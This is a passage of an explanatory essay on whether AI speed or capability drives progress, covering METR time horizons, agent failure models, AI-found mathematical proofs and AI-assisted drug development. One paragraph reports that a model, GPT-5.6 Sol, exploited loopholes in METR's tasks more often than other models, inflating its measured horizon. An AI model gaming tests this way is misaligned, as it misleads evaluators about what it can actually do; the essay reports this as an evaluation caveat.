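The project would probably not have failed if Lyons and Solomon had not still been there to ask, though it might have taken longer. The agents found the counterexample themselves, and Solomon's theory was fifty years old. After the run, Axiom's mathematicians also found a shorter route that used first-generation methods and didn't need the new result.

Human mathematicians would have been in a worse position. If someone had discovered Walter's mistake in 2046, without AI or anyone who remembered the original work, they might have spent years trying to repair it. Meanwhile, everyone whose theorems relied on the classification would have had to decide whether they still trusted it.

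The formalization removes that danger, since anyone can now have a computer check the whole proof. It does much less to preserve the experts' understanding. Reading the code at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about four years, and the reader would mostly learn that each step was correct. A student who wants to know why the proof divides into these cases, or which of its methods might work elsewhere, would learn more from the second-generation books or from talking to Solomon.

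## AI agents on long tasks: speed compared with capability

The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification did work that earlier models couldn't do, yet leading models write text about as fast as they did when GPT-4 was current. A more capable model might finish a long task because it completes the steps faster, or because it gets steps right that a weaker model would get wrong at any speed.

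### How METR measures the length of a task

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data behind METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. METR uses 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a program to sort images, and a computer scores the results. About four engineers attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

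log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time in minutes, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α were 6 and β were 1, the horizon would be 64 minutes, and the agent would complete about 13% of four-hour tasks.

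The formula doesn't include the agent's own working time, so an agent that spends ten minutes on a task scores the same as one that spends five hours, as long as both succeed within METR's limits on time and text.

Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists how the horizon has grown.

| Year | Model | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
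| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 the horizon grew about 180-fold, while writing speed hardly changed. Speed therefore explains very little of the growth.

Newer models do think for longer, though, by writing out their reasoning before they act. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that without written reasoning, models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people roughly three minutes. This time horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the two horizons aren't directly comparable, but written reasoning clearly adds a lot. A faster model could write more of it before a deadline, so speed can add some capability.

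### Why very long tasks are hard to measure

In November 2026, METR published the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

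Even a week-long task is long for this method. Timing four people on each of a hundred month-long tasks would take more than 33 years of work, so METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the 228 tasks had no valid measured time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. METR regards any figure above 16 hours on its older set of tasks as unreliable.

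The measured horizons also depend on how fast METR's human testers worked. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that if the testers were systematically fast or slow by as much as people typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast the horizon is growing than of how long it is.

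Cheating can matter even more. In METR's (2026) tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited loopholes in the tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated. According to R&D World, Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours with those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, equal to about a year and a half of growth if the horizon doubled every four months.

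Multiplying an AI system's time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Why a faster agent fails just as often

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail on longer tasks. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work, where a minute means the amount of work a person does in that time. If the horizon is *h* and the task would take a person *t*, then

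success = 0.5^(t/h)

The horizon works like a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The same kind of per-step loss could ruin the dictionary however fast the editor worked.

Suppose a company wants an agent to rewrite its payroll program, a job that would take a person 100 hours. The agent has a 10-hour horizon and works five times as fast as a person. (These numbers are invented.) The agent's chance of success is 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000.

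| Agent | Time per try | Chance per try |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20 hours | 0.1% |
| Ten times as fast | 2 hours | 0.1% |
| Half as many fatal mistakes | 20 hours | 3% |
| A tenth as many fatal mistakes | 20 hours | 50% |

The faster agent finishes the payroll program in 2 hours instead of 20, but the program is still broken. Halving the rate of fatal mistakes doubles the horizon and makes success about 32 times as likely.

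Even the best agent in the table would succeed only half the time, which isn't reliable enough for paying customers. Under Ord's model, an agent completes 80% of tasks about a third as long as its horizon, and 99% of tasks about a seventieth as long. For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, that means tasks of about 3 hours at 80% success and about 9 minutes at 99%.

### What improves the odds

An agent can make fewer fatal mistakes, or notice them and recover. If the payroll agent caught and repaired nine out of ten mistakes before they did harm, it would do as well as an agent that made a tenth as many.

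The company could also let the agent try again. If it can recognize a working program, it needs about 710 independent tries for a 50% chance of getting one. One agent would take about 19 months to make them. An agent ten times as fast would take two months, and so would ten ordinary copies, because no try depends on the result of another.

The agent finishes much sooner if its work is checked in stages. Suppose the company divides the program into ten parts, each worth 10 hours of human work, and has a test that shows whether a part is right. The agent has a 50% chance of getting a part right on each try, so it needs two tries per part on average. It finishes the program after about 20 tries of 2 hours each, or 40 hours, without getting any faster or more accurate.

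This depends on the quality of the tests. If they miss one in ten faulty parts, the finished program has only a 39% chance of being entirely correct, compared with 90% if they miss one in a hundred. Lean checks proofs almost perfectly, which is one reason agents could build proofs millions of lines long.

Retrying also doesn't help if the agent makes the same mistake every time. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon. If its attempts had been independent, each with a 50% chance of success, ten attempts at each task would have solved nearly all of them. Instead, even unlimited attempts would have left that third unsolved, and working ten times faster would only have produced the same failures sooner.

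### How well the constant-failure model fits

Ord found that the model fit METR's data about as well as METR's curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. In METR's measurements, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of success on 59-minute tasks and an 80% chance on 15-minute tasks. The 80% task length was therefore about a quarter of the 50% length, whereas Ord's model predicts about a third.

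People didn't fit a constant failure rate as well. They succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant rate would give them about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different abilities.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that the model was probably wrong for AI agents too. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had added one more number, *k*:

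success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If *k* is 1, this is the original model. If *k* is less than 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With a 10-hour horizon, the value of *k* makes a large difference on long tasks.

| Failure pattern | 1-hour task | 10-hour task | 100-hour task |
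|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| People (*k* = 0.37) | 74% | 50% | 20% |

The payroll agent's chance may therefore be closer to one in 16 than one in 1,000. But *k* has hardly changed as models have improved. Newer models fail less often at every stage of a task, but they haven't become noticeably more like people in how they hold up on long tasks.

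A value below 1 could come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord pointed out in his first essay, so it doesn't prove that agents recover from mistakes. Suppose an agent has a 60-hour horizon on databases and a 3-hour horizon on graphics, and half the tasks are of each kind. Its overall horizon is about 10 hours, and it completes about 16% of 100-hour tasks. Nearly all of these successes are on databases. The combined figures make the agent look good at long tasks, even though its chance of completing a 100-hour graphics task is practically zero.

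The constant-failure model is least accurate for some large, precisely specified projects. By February 2026, Cotra notes, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), work that would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but under the model, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would have about a one in a trillion chance of completing 480 hours of work, roughly three months for one person. Agents probably do better than the model predicts because they can test a compiler on thousands of small programs and fix whatever fails, much as the company tested its payroll program in stages.

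### When a better model saves time

A more capable model can look just like a faster one to the person using it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so using the better model was equivalent to a 1.8-fold speed-up.

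That ratio can be calculated only because people could reach the result with either model. People with Opus 4.6 might need far more than 1.8 times as long to match what the Fable 5 group had after eight hours, and they might never match it if it relied on an idea they and their model couldn't find. A gain that only saves a few hours on one project could therefore determine whether someone finishes a different one.

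### Open-ended research

Agents can carry out research well without finding the ideas it needs. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents tackled the main question of an unpublished paper. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Since the agents finished the engineering in time, extra speed probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may harshly judge work that answers their question differently.

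*An apple picking model for AI R&D* contrasts improvements that come from executing a familiar strategy better with those that need a new method. An AI system made a piece of code for predicting protein structures more than 15% faster than the best human version, using a strategy that experts called similar to people's "but executed better". Human researchers achieved a gain of similar size by inventing Muon, a new way of adjusting a model during training, which cut the time for one standard training run by 21%. An agent that is fast and careful may do very well at the first kind of work without being able to do the second.

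### A hundred agent-years in 88 hours

In September 2026, AI agents solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could speed up without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

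Ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, which adds up to about 100 years of work for one agent. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 41 tokens a second each. That is slightly less than the 45 that Artificial Analysis lists for GPT-6 Astra, so no agent was thinking unusually fast. A single agent would have had to write about 400,000 tokens a second to produce as much in 88 hours.

Here, copies working in parallel shortened the project from more than a lifetime to less than four days, as a very fast mind might also have done. A single agent would have avoided some duplicated work, so the estimate of a century is probably too high, but it would have been unlikely to finish within one researcher's career.

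This was possible only because the proof didn't need a chain of thought longer than the roughly 13 million tokens an agent could produce in 88 hours. OpenAI asked groups of agents to try different approaches, later collected the most useful insights from each group, and used them to direct the other groups. The agents also exchanged 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent per hour.

In a smaller project, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and solved a similar problem for fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly. That amounts to seven months of work for one agent, so a single agent might have solved it within a year. Because of this result, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the solution.

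The quality of the thinking must also have mattered. OpenAI used a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" and replaced it with a further-trained version during the run. If twenty mathematicians had spent half their time on the problem since 1934, they would have put in more than 900 years of thought, nine times the agents' total. They would have lacked today's techniques for most of that time, and an agent-year isn't the same as a human year, but the amount of thinking alone doesn't seem to explain the result. Nobody has reported giving 10,000 weaker agents the same problem, which would show how much the stronger model contributed.

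Some of the credit is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related problems. OpenAI denies seeing their work but can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

The contrast with the two unpublished papers is striking, but the projects differ in too many ways to tell which one mattered. OpenAI used a stronger model, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars", perhaps a thousand times the computing budget of the agents working on the papers. Mathematicians also don't need to run an experiment to test each idea, and Lean could confirm that the final proof was correct.

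### What this means for forecasts

If the horizon is now one working week (40 hours) and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year (2,000 hours) in about 20 months and ten working years in about 32 months. Under the constant-failure model, an 80% chance of success would take about six months longer to reach than a 50% chance, and a 99% chance about 22 months longer. With Hamilton's lower values of *k*, high reliability would take even longer.

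These dates apply to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and easy to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

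Horizons on everyday research work may be far shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's trend. Naam calculates that the extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the real figures would be about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the trend predicted. The gap may partly reflect the tasks people choose, since researchers can give an agent a vague or even impossible job that would never appear in METR's tests.

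Anyone forecasting which projects will become possible also has to specify what kind of improvement they expect. If a new model only helps people learn faster, it has the same effect as a higher *s*. That could determine whether the historian who needs eight languages ever finishes a book, but it wouldn't help someone waiting for oak seedlings to grow.

If the new model makes fewer mistakes, people can trust it with longer tasks even when they are in no hurry. Halving its failure rate doubles the length of task it can do at any given reliability, so the payroll program becomes worth attempting even though each try still takes 20 hours. This kind of progress is fairly smooth, so a trend in time horizons can help predict it.

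New ability is harder to predict. If part of the payroll program is written in an old language that the agent can't read, the agent has no chance of success, however much it improves at everything else. The project becomes possible as soon as a model can read that language.

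## Developing a new medicine: when trials set the pace

A new medicine usually takes more than ten years to reach patients, and most of that time is spent testing it in people. AI now does some of the thinking, but it doesn't make patients get better or worse any faster.

### From target to approval

A drug programme starts with a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target and try it on cells and animals. If it seems safe enough, the company tests it in people in three phases and then asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to approve it.

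| Stage | What happens | Drugs that pass | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers choose a target and design a molecule | – | Thinking and laboratory work |
| Preclinical tests | Laboratories check safety in animals | – | Laboratory work |
| Phase I | A few dozen people, often healthy, take the first doses | 47% | Observing people |
| Phase II | A small group of patients takes the drug | 28% | Recruiting and observing patients |
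| Phase III | A much larger group takes the drug or a comparison treatment | 55% | Recruiting and observing patients |
| Review | The regulator checks the evidence | 92% | Review |

The success rates come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* and cover 2014 to 2023. Multiplying them gives a drug entering Phase I a 6.7% chance of approval. More than 75% of drugs passed Phase I in 2006–08, but a much smaller share passes now. This is partly because companies now look for early signs of benefit and drop drugs that show none.

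Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, puts a typical discovery stage at 2.5 to 4 years. IQVIA (2026), which runs clinical trials and analyses data about them, reports that development in people took a median of 10 years in 2025. According to slides published by the US think tank ITIF (2024), the time from the first patent filing or first human subject to launch is 11 to 16 years.

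### Twelve years, four of them thinking

Suppose a company needs 12 years to develop a drug. Four of them are thinking time, which goes on choosing the target, designing the molecule, planning trials and analysing results. The other eight go on laboratory tests, recruitment, observation and review. Suppose also that there is a 5% risk each year that the company cancels the programme. (These numbers are invented.)

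| Speed-up | Total time | Chance that the company doesn't cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 years | 55% |
| 2 | 10 years | 61% |
| 10 | 8.4 years | 66% |
| No limit | 8 years | 67% |

By Amdahl's law, faster thinking alone can make the programme at most 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the speed of thought saves two years, but going from ten times normal speed to infinitely fast saves less than five months. A company that thought at normal speed but halved the waiting would finish in eight years, the same as one that thought infinitely fast.

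Speed can still decide whether a company develops the drug at all. A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, and companies file long before they have anything to sell. Suppose this company files after three years and has nine years left before it can sell the drug, two of them spent thinking and seven waiting. If it needs 12 years of sales under patent to earn its money back, it has to reach the market within eight years of filing, so it must think at least twice as fast. If it needs 14 years, it has to reach the market within six, which no speed-up in thinking can achieve because the waiting alone takes seven. Many countries extend drug patents to make up for some of the time spent on trials, which makes this problem less common.

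### A vaccine designed in two days

Scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and government researchers settled on the design of an mRNA vaccine, which gives cells instructions for making a piece of the virus. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. The phase III trial began on 27 July with about 30,000 participants, and the FDA authorized the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December.

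The vaccine took 342 days to go from sequence to authorization, and designing it instantly would have saved only two of them. But the design took two days only because researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses. They knew which protein to copy and how to hold it in a shape that the immune system would learn to recognize. Faster thinking could have shortened those earlier years, if someone had been willing to fund the work before the pandemic.

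In Phase III, the researchers had to wait for participants to catch COVID-19 in their everyday lives. At the main analysis, 185 people given a placebo had fallen ill, compared with 11 given the vaccine. The virus was spreading quickly in the United States that autumn, so the cases came in within months. In a country with few infections, the same trial might have taken years.

Companies also started each phase before finishing the last and made doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Governments paid much of the cost, so a failure would not have ruined the companies. Overlapping the phases removed most of the usual gaps between trials without anyone thinking faster.

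In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that mRNA vaccines should have been approved in about two months instead of the nine he says it took. Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart, so two months after the first injection, the earliest volunteers were only a month past their second. Regulators would have had to judge the vaccine by antibody levels, or let researchers infect volunteers on purpose. Earlier approval might have saved many lives, but millions of people would have received the vaccine with less evidence of its safety. Even the full trial was too small to reveal the rare heart inflammation that doctors noticed in 2021.

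### An AI-designed drug in its last trial

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Two existing drugs slow the decline but don't reverse it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico found the drug. One AI program combined data from patients' tissue with papers, grant applications and trial records, and ranked the protein TNIK as the best target. A second AI program designed molecules to fit it. The first molecules chemists made bound tightly to TNIK, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly, so the team had to improve the design. The team went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months.

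Insilico now takes 12 to 18 months on average to reach this point, and makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per programme. These are the company's own figures, and the comparison with a typical 2.5 to 4 years probably involves different kinds of drugs. If the comparison is roughly fair, AI saved 1 to 2.5 years on rentosertib.

The trials have already taken longer than the discovery. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company took 30 months to go from starting the project to its first tests in people, which began in late 2021. After trials in healthy volunteers, the company started a Phase IIa trial in June 2023. Enrolling 71 patients at 22 hospitals in China took nine months. Each patient took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, and the last one finished in August 2024.

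In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report that the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air after 12 weeks (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 ml). The 17 patients on placebo lost an average of 20.3 ml, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 ml to a gain of 75.6 ml. Side effects were about equally common in all groups, though some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

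The gain is large enough to matter to patients, since *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* (2026) puts the smallest meaningful difference at about 80 ml. But the groups were tiny, and a rough calculation from the two intervals suggests the true difference between drug and placebo could be anywhere from about zero to 240 ml. The researchers called the quality-of-life results "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC, a medical news site.

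Insilico skipped the usual next step in China, a larger Phase IIb trial, and went straight to Phase III, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The company plans to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient, about 25 months after the last Phase IIa patient had finished. That gap was much longer than the Phase IIa trial itself and may have used up all the time that AI saved in discovery.

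If Insilico recruits at the Phase IIa pace of about eight patients a month, it will finish enrolling patients in early 2030 and treating them in early 2031. At twice that pace, it could finish in 2029. Many people diagnosed with the disease in 2026 will have died by then, so the drug will come too late to help them.

### Waits set by biology, recruitment and rules

Some waits in drug trials depend on how fast the disease changes. Researchers can't see in a week whether a drug slows lung scarring over a year, and a drug that prevents dementia might need a trial lasting a decade. In rentosertib's Phase IIa trial, the wait to see the drug's effect was only 12 weeks per patient, yet the trial took 14 months. Most of that time was spent finding patients and waiting for the last ones to finish.

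In 2025, the IQVIA Institute identified enrolment as the largest opportunity to shorten trials. AI could help by searching medical records for suitable patients or predicting which hospitals will recruit well. But it can't increase the number of people who have a disease, and companies developing drugs for the same rare disease compete for the same few patients.

AI has not yet made development faster overall. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that trials took longer in 2025 than the year before and that the gaps between them grew by three months. The combined time matched the longest of the past decade, according to Roland's (2026) blog post about the report, *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. Some of the time between trials is spent thinking, as researchers analyse one trial and design the next. The rest is spent raising money,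 getting permission and signing contracts with hospitals.

Regulators can shorten waits caused by their own rules, and they changed several of those rules in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to replace some animal tests, starting with antibody drugs. In June it announced vouchers for selected drugs, aiming to review them in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. In February 2026 its leaders said that one main trial with supporting evidence, instead of two main trials, would normally be enough for approval.

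Faster review saves little time because review is a small part of development. Cutting it from eleven months to two would shorten a ten-year development to about nine and a quarter years. Asking for one main trial instead of two may save more money than time, since companies often run both at once, but it could save years for a company that can only afford one trial at a time.

Regulators are also preparing for AI. Roland mentions draft FDA guidance for companies that use AI in their applications, and a new Chief AI Technology Officer post at Japan's drug regulator. Clear rules might prevent delays when more applications depend on AI.

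### How a better drug shortens its own trials

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it does more good than harm. Testing a drug with a large effect takes far fewer patients.

The standard formula shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo, has a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there, and should have a 90% chance of detecting a real one. The number of patients needed in each group is about

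n = 21 × (σ/Δ)²

Here Δ is the average benefit and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. Doubling the benefit cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter. The intervals in the rentosertib trial imply that σ is about 180 ml, which gives these results for a drug whose trial enrolls eight new patients a month.

| True benefit over placebo | Patients needed in total | Time to recruit them |
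|---|---|---|
| 120 ml | 95 | 1 year |
| 60 ml | 380 | 4 years |
| 30 ml | 1,510 | 16 years |

A real company would use more hospitals for the larger trials, so the last row exaggerates the delay. A trial must also be large enough to reveal side effects, however well the drug works. Still, a designer who found a drug four times as effective could save more years than one who found an ordinary drug instantly. That advantage comes from quality rather than speed, although a faster mind might also find the better drug by considering more candidates in the same time.

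Earlier measures of benefit can also shorten a trial. Patients with pulmonary fibrosis usually care most about living longer, but researchers would need years to count enough deaths, so they measure lung capacity instead. In the Phase IIa trial, blood levels of a protein involved in scarring also fell in treated patients, and those with the largest fall tended to gain the most lung capacity. If the protein's level at 12 weeks reliably predicted patients' health after a year, a later trial might need only 12 weeks of treatment. But a drug can improve a blood test result without helping the patient, so researchers must first run long trials to find out whether the test is reliable.

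Avoiding failures would save time and money. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (2026) attributes about 75% of development costs to drugs that fail. A small company whose only drug fails in Phase III, after ten years of work, may not have the money to start again.

There is some evidence that AI helps drugs pass Phase I, the first stage of clinical trials. Roland reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs from small companies passed Phase I in the latest three-year period, a far higher share than for comparable drugs developed without AI. They did no better in Phase II, where researchers first look closely at whether a drug works. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an earlier group of AI-discovered molecules. Nearly 90% passed Phase I, compared with 40–65% historically, but about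 40% passed Phase II, roughly the usual rate.

Roland points out that if AI were just pushing weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should fail in Phase II, and they don't. But the number of drugs is small, and many act on well-understood targets with familiar chemistry, so they may have been safer from the start. With Norstella's rates for the other stages, a 75% success rate in Phase I would raise the overall chance of approval from 6.7% to 10.6%. Doubling the Phase II success rate instead would raise it to 13.3%, but AI would have to get better at predicting which targets matter in human disease.

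### Amodei's century of biology in a decade

Economists call the extra output from one more worker the "marginal returns to labour". An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. Amodei applies the same idea to intelligence. He asks how much being smarter helps with a task, and names five things that get in the way once intelligence is plentiful.

- **The speed of the physical world.** Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and human trials can take years.
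- **Data.** Biologists have plenty of measurements, but few that isolate one effect from thousands of others.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** The chemistry of the body has so many connected parts that it is hard to predict what changing one of them will do.
- **Human constraints.** Trials involve bureaucracy and rules, some of which Amodei considers unnecessary.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence can get around these.

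Amodei nevertheless predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after it is developed. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his definition of such AI, which includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He imagines many of these systems running experiments through robots and human assistants, as well as analysing data.

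The forecast depends on Amodei's view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or change living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He believes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but nobody used it to edit genes for another 25 years. Since many discoveries don't depend on one another, AI systems could also work on them in parallel.

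These arguments are reasonable but have weaknesses. Researchers who make one big discovery get more money, better equipment and stronger students, which would help them make another even if they were no more skilled than their rivals. CRISPR looks like an obvious opportunity now because it worked. In the 1980s it was one of many curious findings in bacteria, and a cleverer biologist might still have needed years of experiments to pick it out.

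Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in one year. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments have to be repeated a certain number of times to learn things that nobody can work out by logic. He regards this as a fixed delay, but thinks a great deal of other work could happen in parallel, so he is more open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years than to a hundred years in one.

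He also expects the limits to loosen with time, except those set by physical laws. At first AI would have to wait for existing laboratories and trials. Later it could help build better instruments, reform the trial system, find countries with less bureaucracy, or develop laboratory methods that replace some experiments on animals and people.

Amodei suggests that a drug that works very well could go from start to finish in about one year. That was possible for the COVID-19 vaccine, but it wouldn't be for rentosertib, whose Phase III trial alone treats each patient for a year. His larger forecast could still be right, because companies can test hundreds of drugs at the same time. Even if each drug took five years, companies could fit two rounds into a decade, and researchers could use the results of the first to choose drugs for the second.

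### Where a tenfold limit might come from

A hundred years of progress in ten is a tenfold speed-up, and Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, reads the figure as a case of Amdahl's law. If 90% of scientific labour is routine, and AI makes that part take almost no time, the remaining 10% limits the overall speed-up to

1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

In this account, the remaining 10% is a chain of new insights. Each one depends on understanding the results of the last, so adding more AI agents doesn't shorten the chain.

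The upper limit of 10 depends heavily on the split between 90% and 10%, which nobody has measured and Liang introduces with an "if". If 80% of the work were routine, the limit would be 5, and if 95% were, it would be 20. The formula also requires shares of time, but Liang's split is of labour, and a small amount of work can take many years if people have to wait for the results. Liang considers a tenfold speed-up of the routine part plausible, but that would make research as a whole only 5.3 times as fast, so a century of progress would take 19 years.

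The rest of the model is about how much human effort it takes to direct AI agents, and it makes five assumptions. A project consists of roughly independent decisions. Each decision is either routine, and the AI can make it, or novel, and a person must. People have to check the AI's work themselves. They know what they want before they start, and the AI doesn't learn during the project. Liang acknowledges that these assumptions could fail. Automatic tests can replace much of the checking, as Lean does in mathematics, and an AI that learned as it worked would need less and less help. No one has measured the share of novel decisions in drug research, or tested the assumption that it stays constant as projects get larger. Liang's simulations can't be used to do either, because the share and its constancy are inputs to them.

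The model also leaves out physical delays. Liang notes that even if AI designed a perfect drug in seconds, clinical trials would still take years, and that such delays add to the time the insight chain takes. Overall, drug development would therefore be less than ten times as fast unless trials also became shorter.

Amodei and Liang arrive at the same figure, but they disagree about what a faster mind could do. Liang treats the chain of insights as the bottleneck, and writes that an AI thinking 100 times faster than a person could get through a year of insights in a few days. Amodei argues that the bottleneck is largely experiments, which take just as long however fast anyone thinks.

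The evidence from medicine so far fits Amodei's account better. Moderna needed two days for the design and 340 for everything else, and Insilico has already spent about twice as long testing rentosertib in people as it took to get the drug to human trials. But both drugs were in development before AI systems could do much research on their own. If the main shortage turns out to be ideas about which targets cause disease, and better trials can't supply them, more of the delay would be thinking time, and faster thinking would save more years than these two cases suggest.

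## The Human Genome Project: speeding up the slow step

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. In "Thinkism", an essay on his blog *The Technium*, he argues that no mind could discover how cells age just by reading every published paper, or get from past nuclear experiments to a working fusion reactor in a day. Some of the facts it would need aren't in the literature, so someone has to do experiments to find them.

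Many of those experiments take months or years because they depend on how fast cells metabolize. Simulations don't avoid this delay, since someone has to check them against real cells. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly accepts that a very capable AI would speed up science, but he objects to predictions of instant results. He quotes one in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours, orders proteins from laboratories by email and has working nanotechnology within days.

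### How a fast thinker could shorten experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, agree that waiting for experimental results would probably become the bottleneck for a very fast mind. They discuss this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

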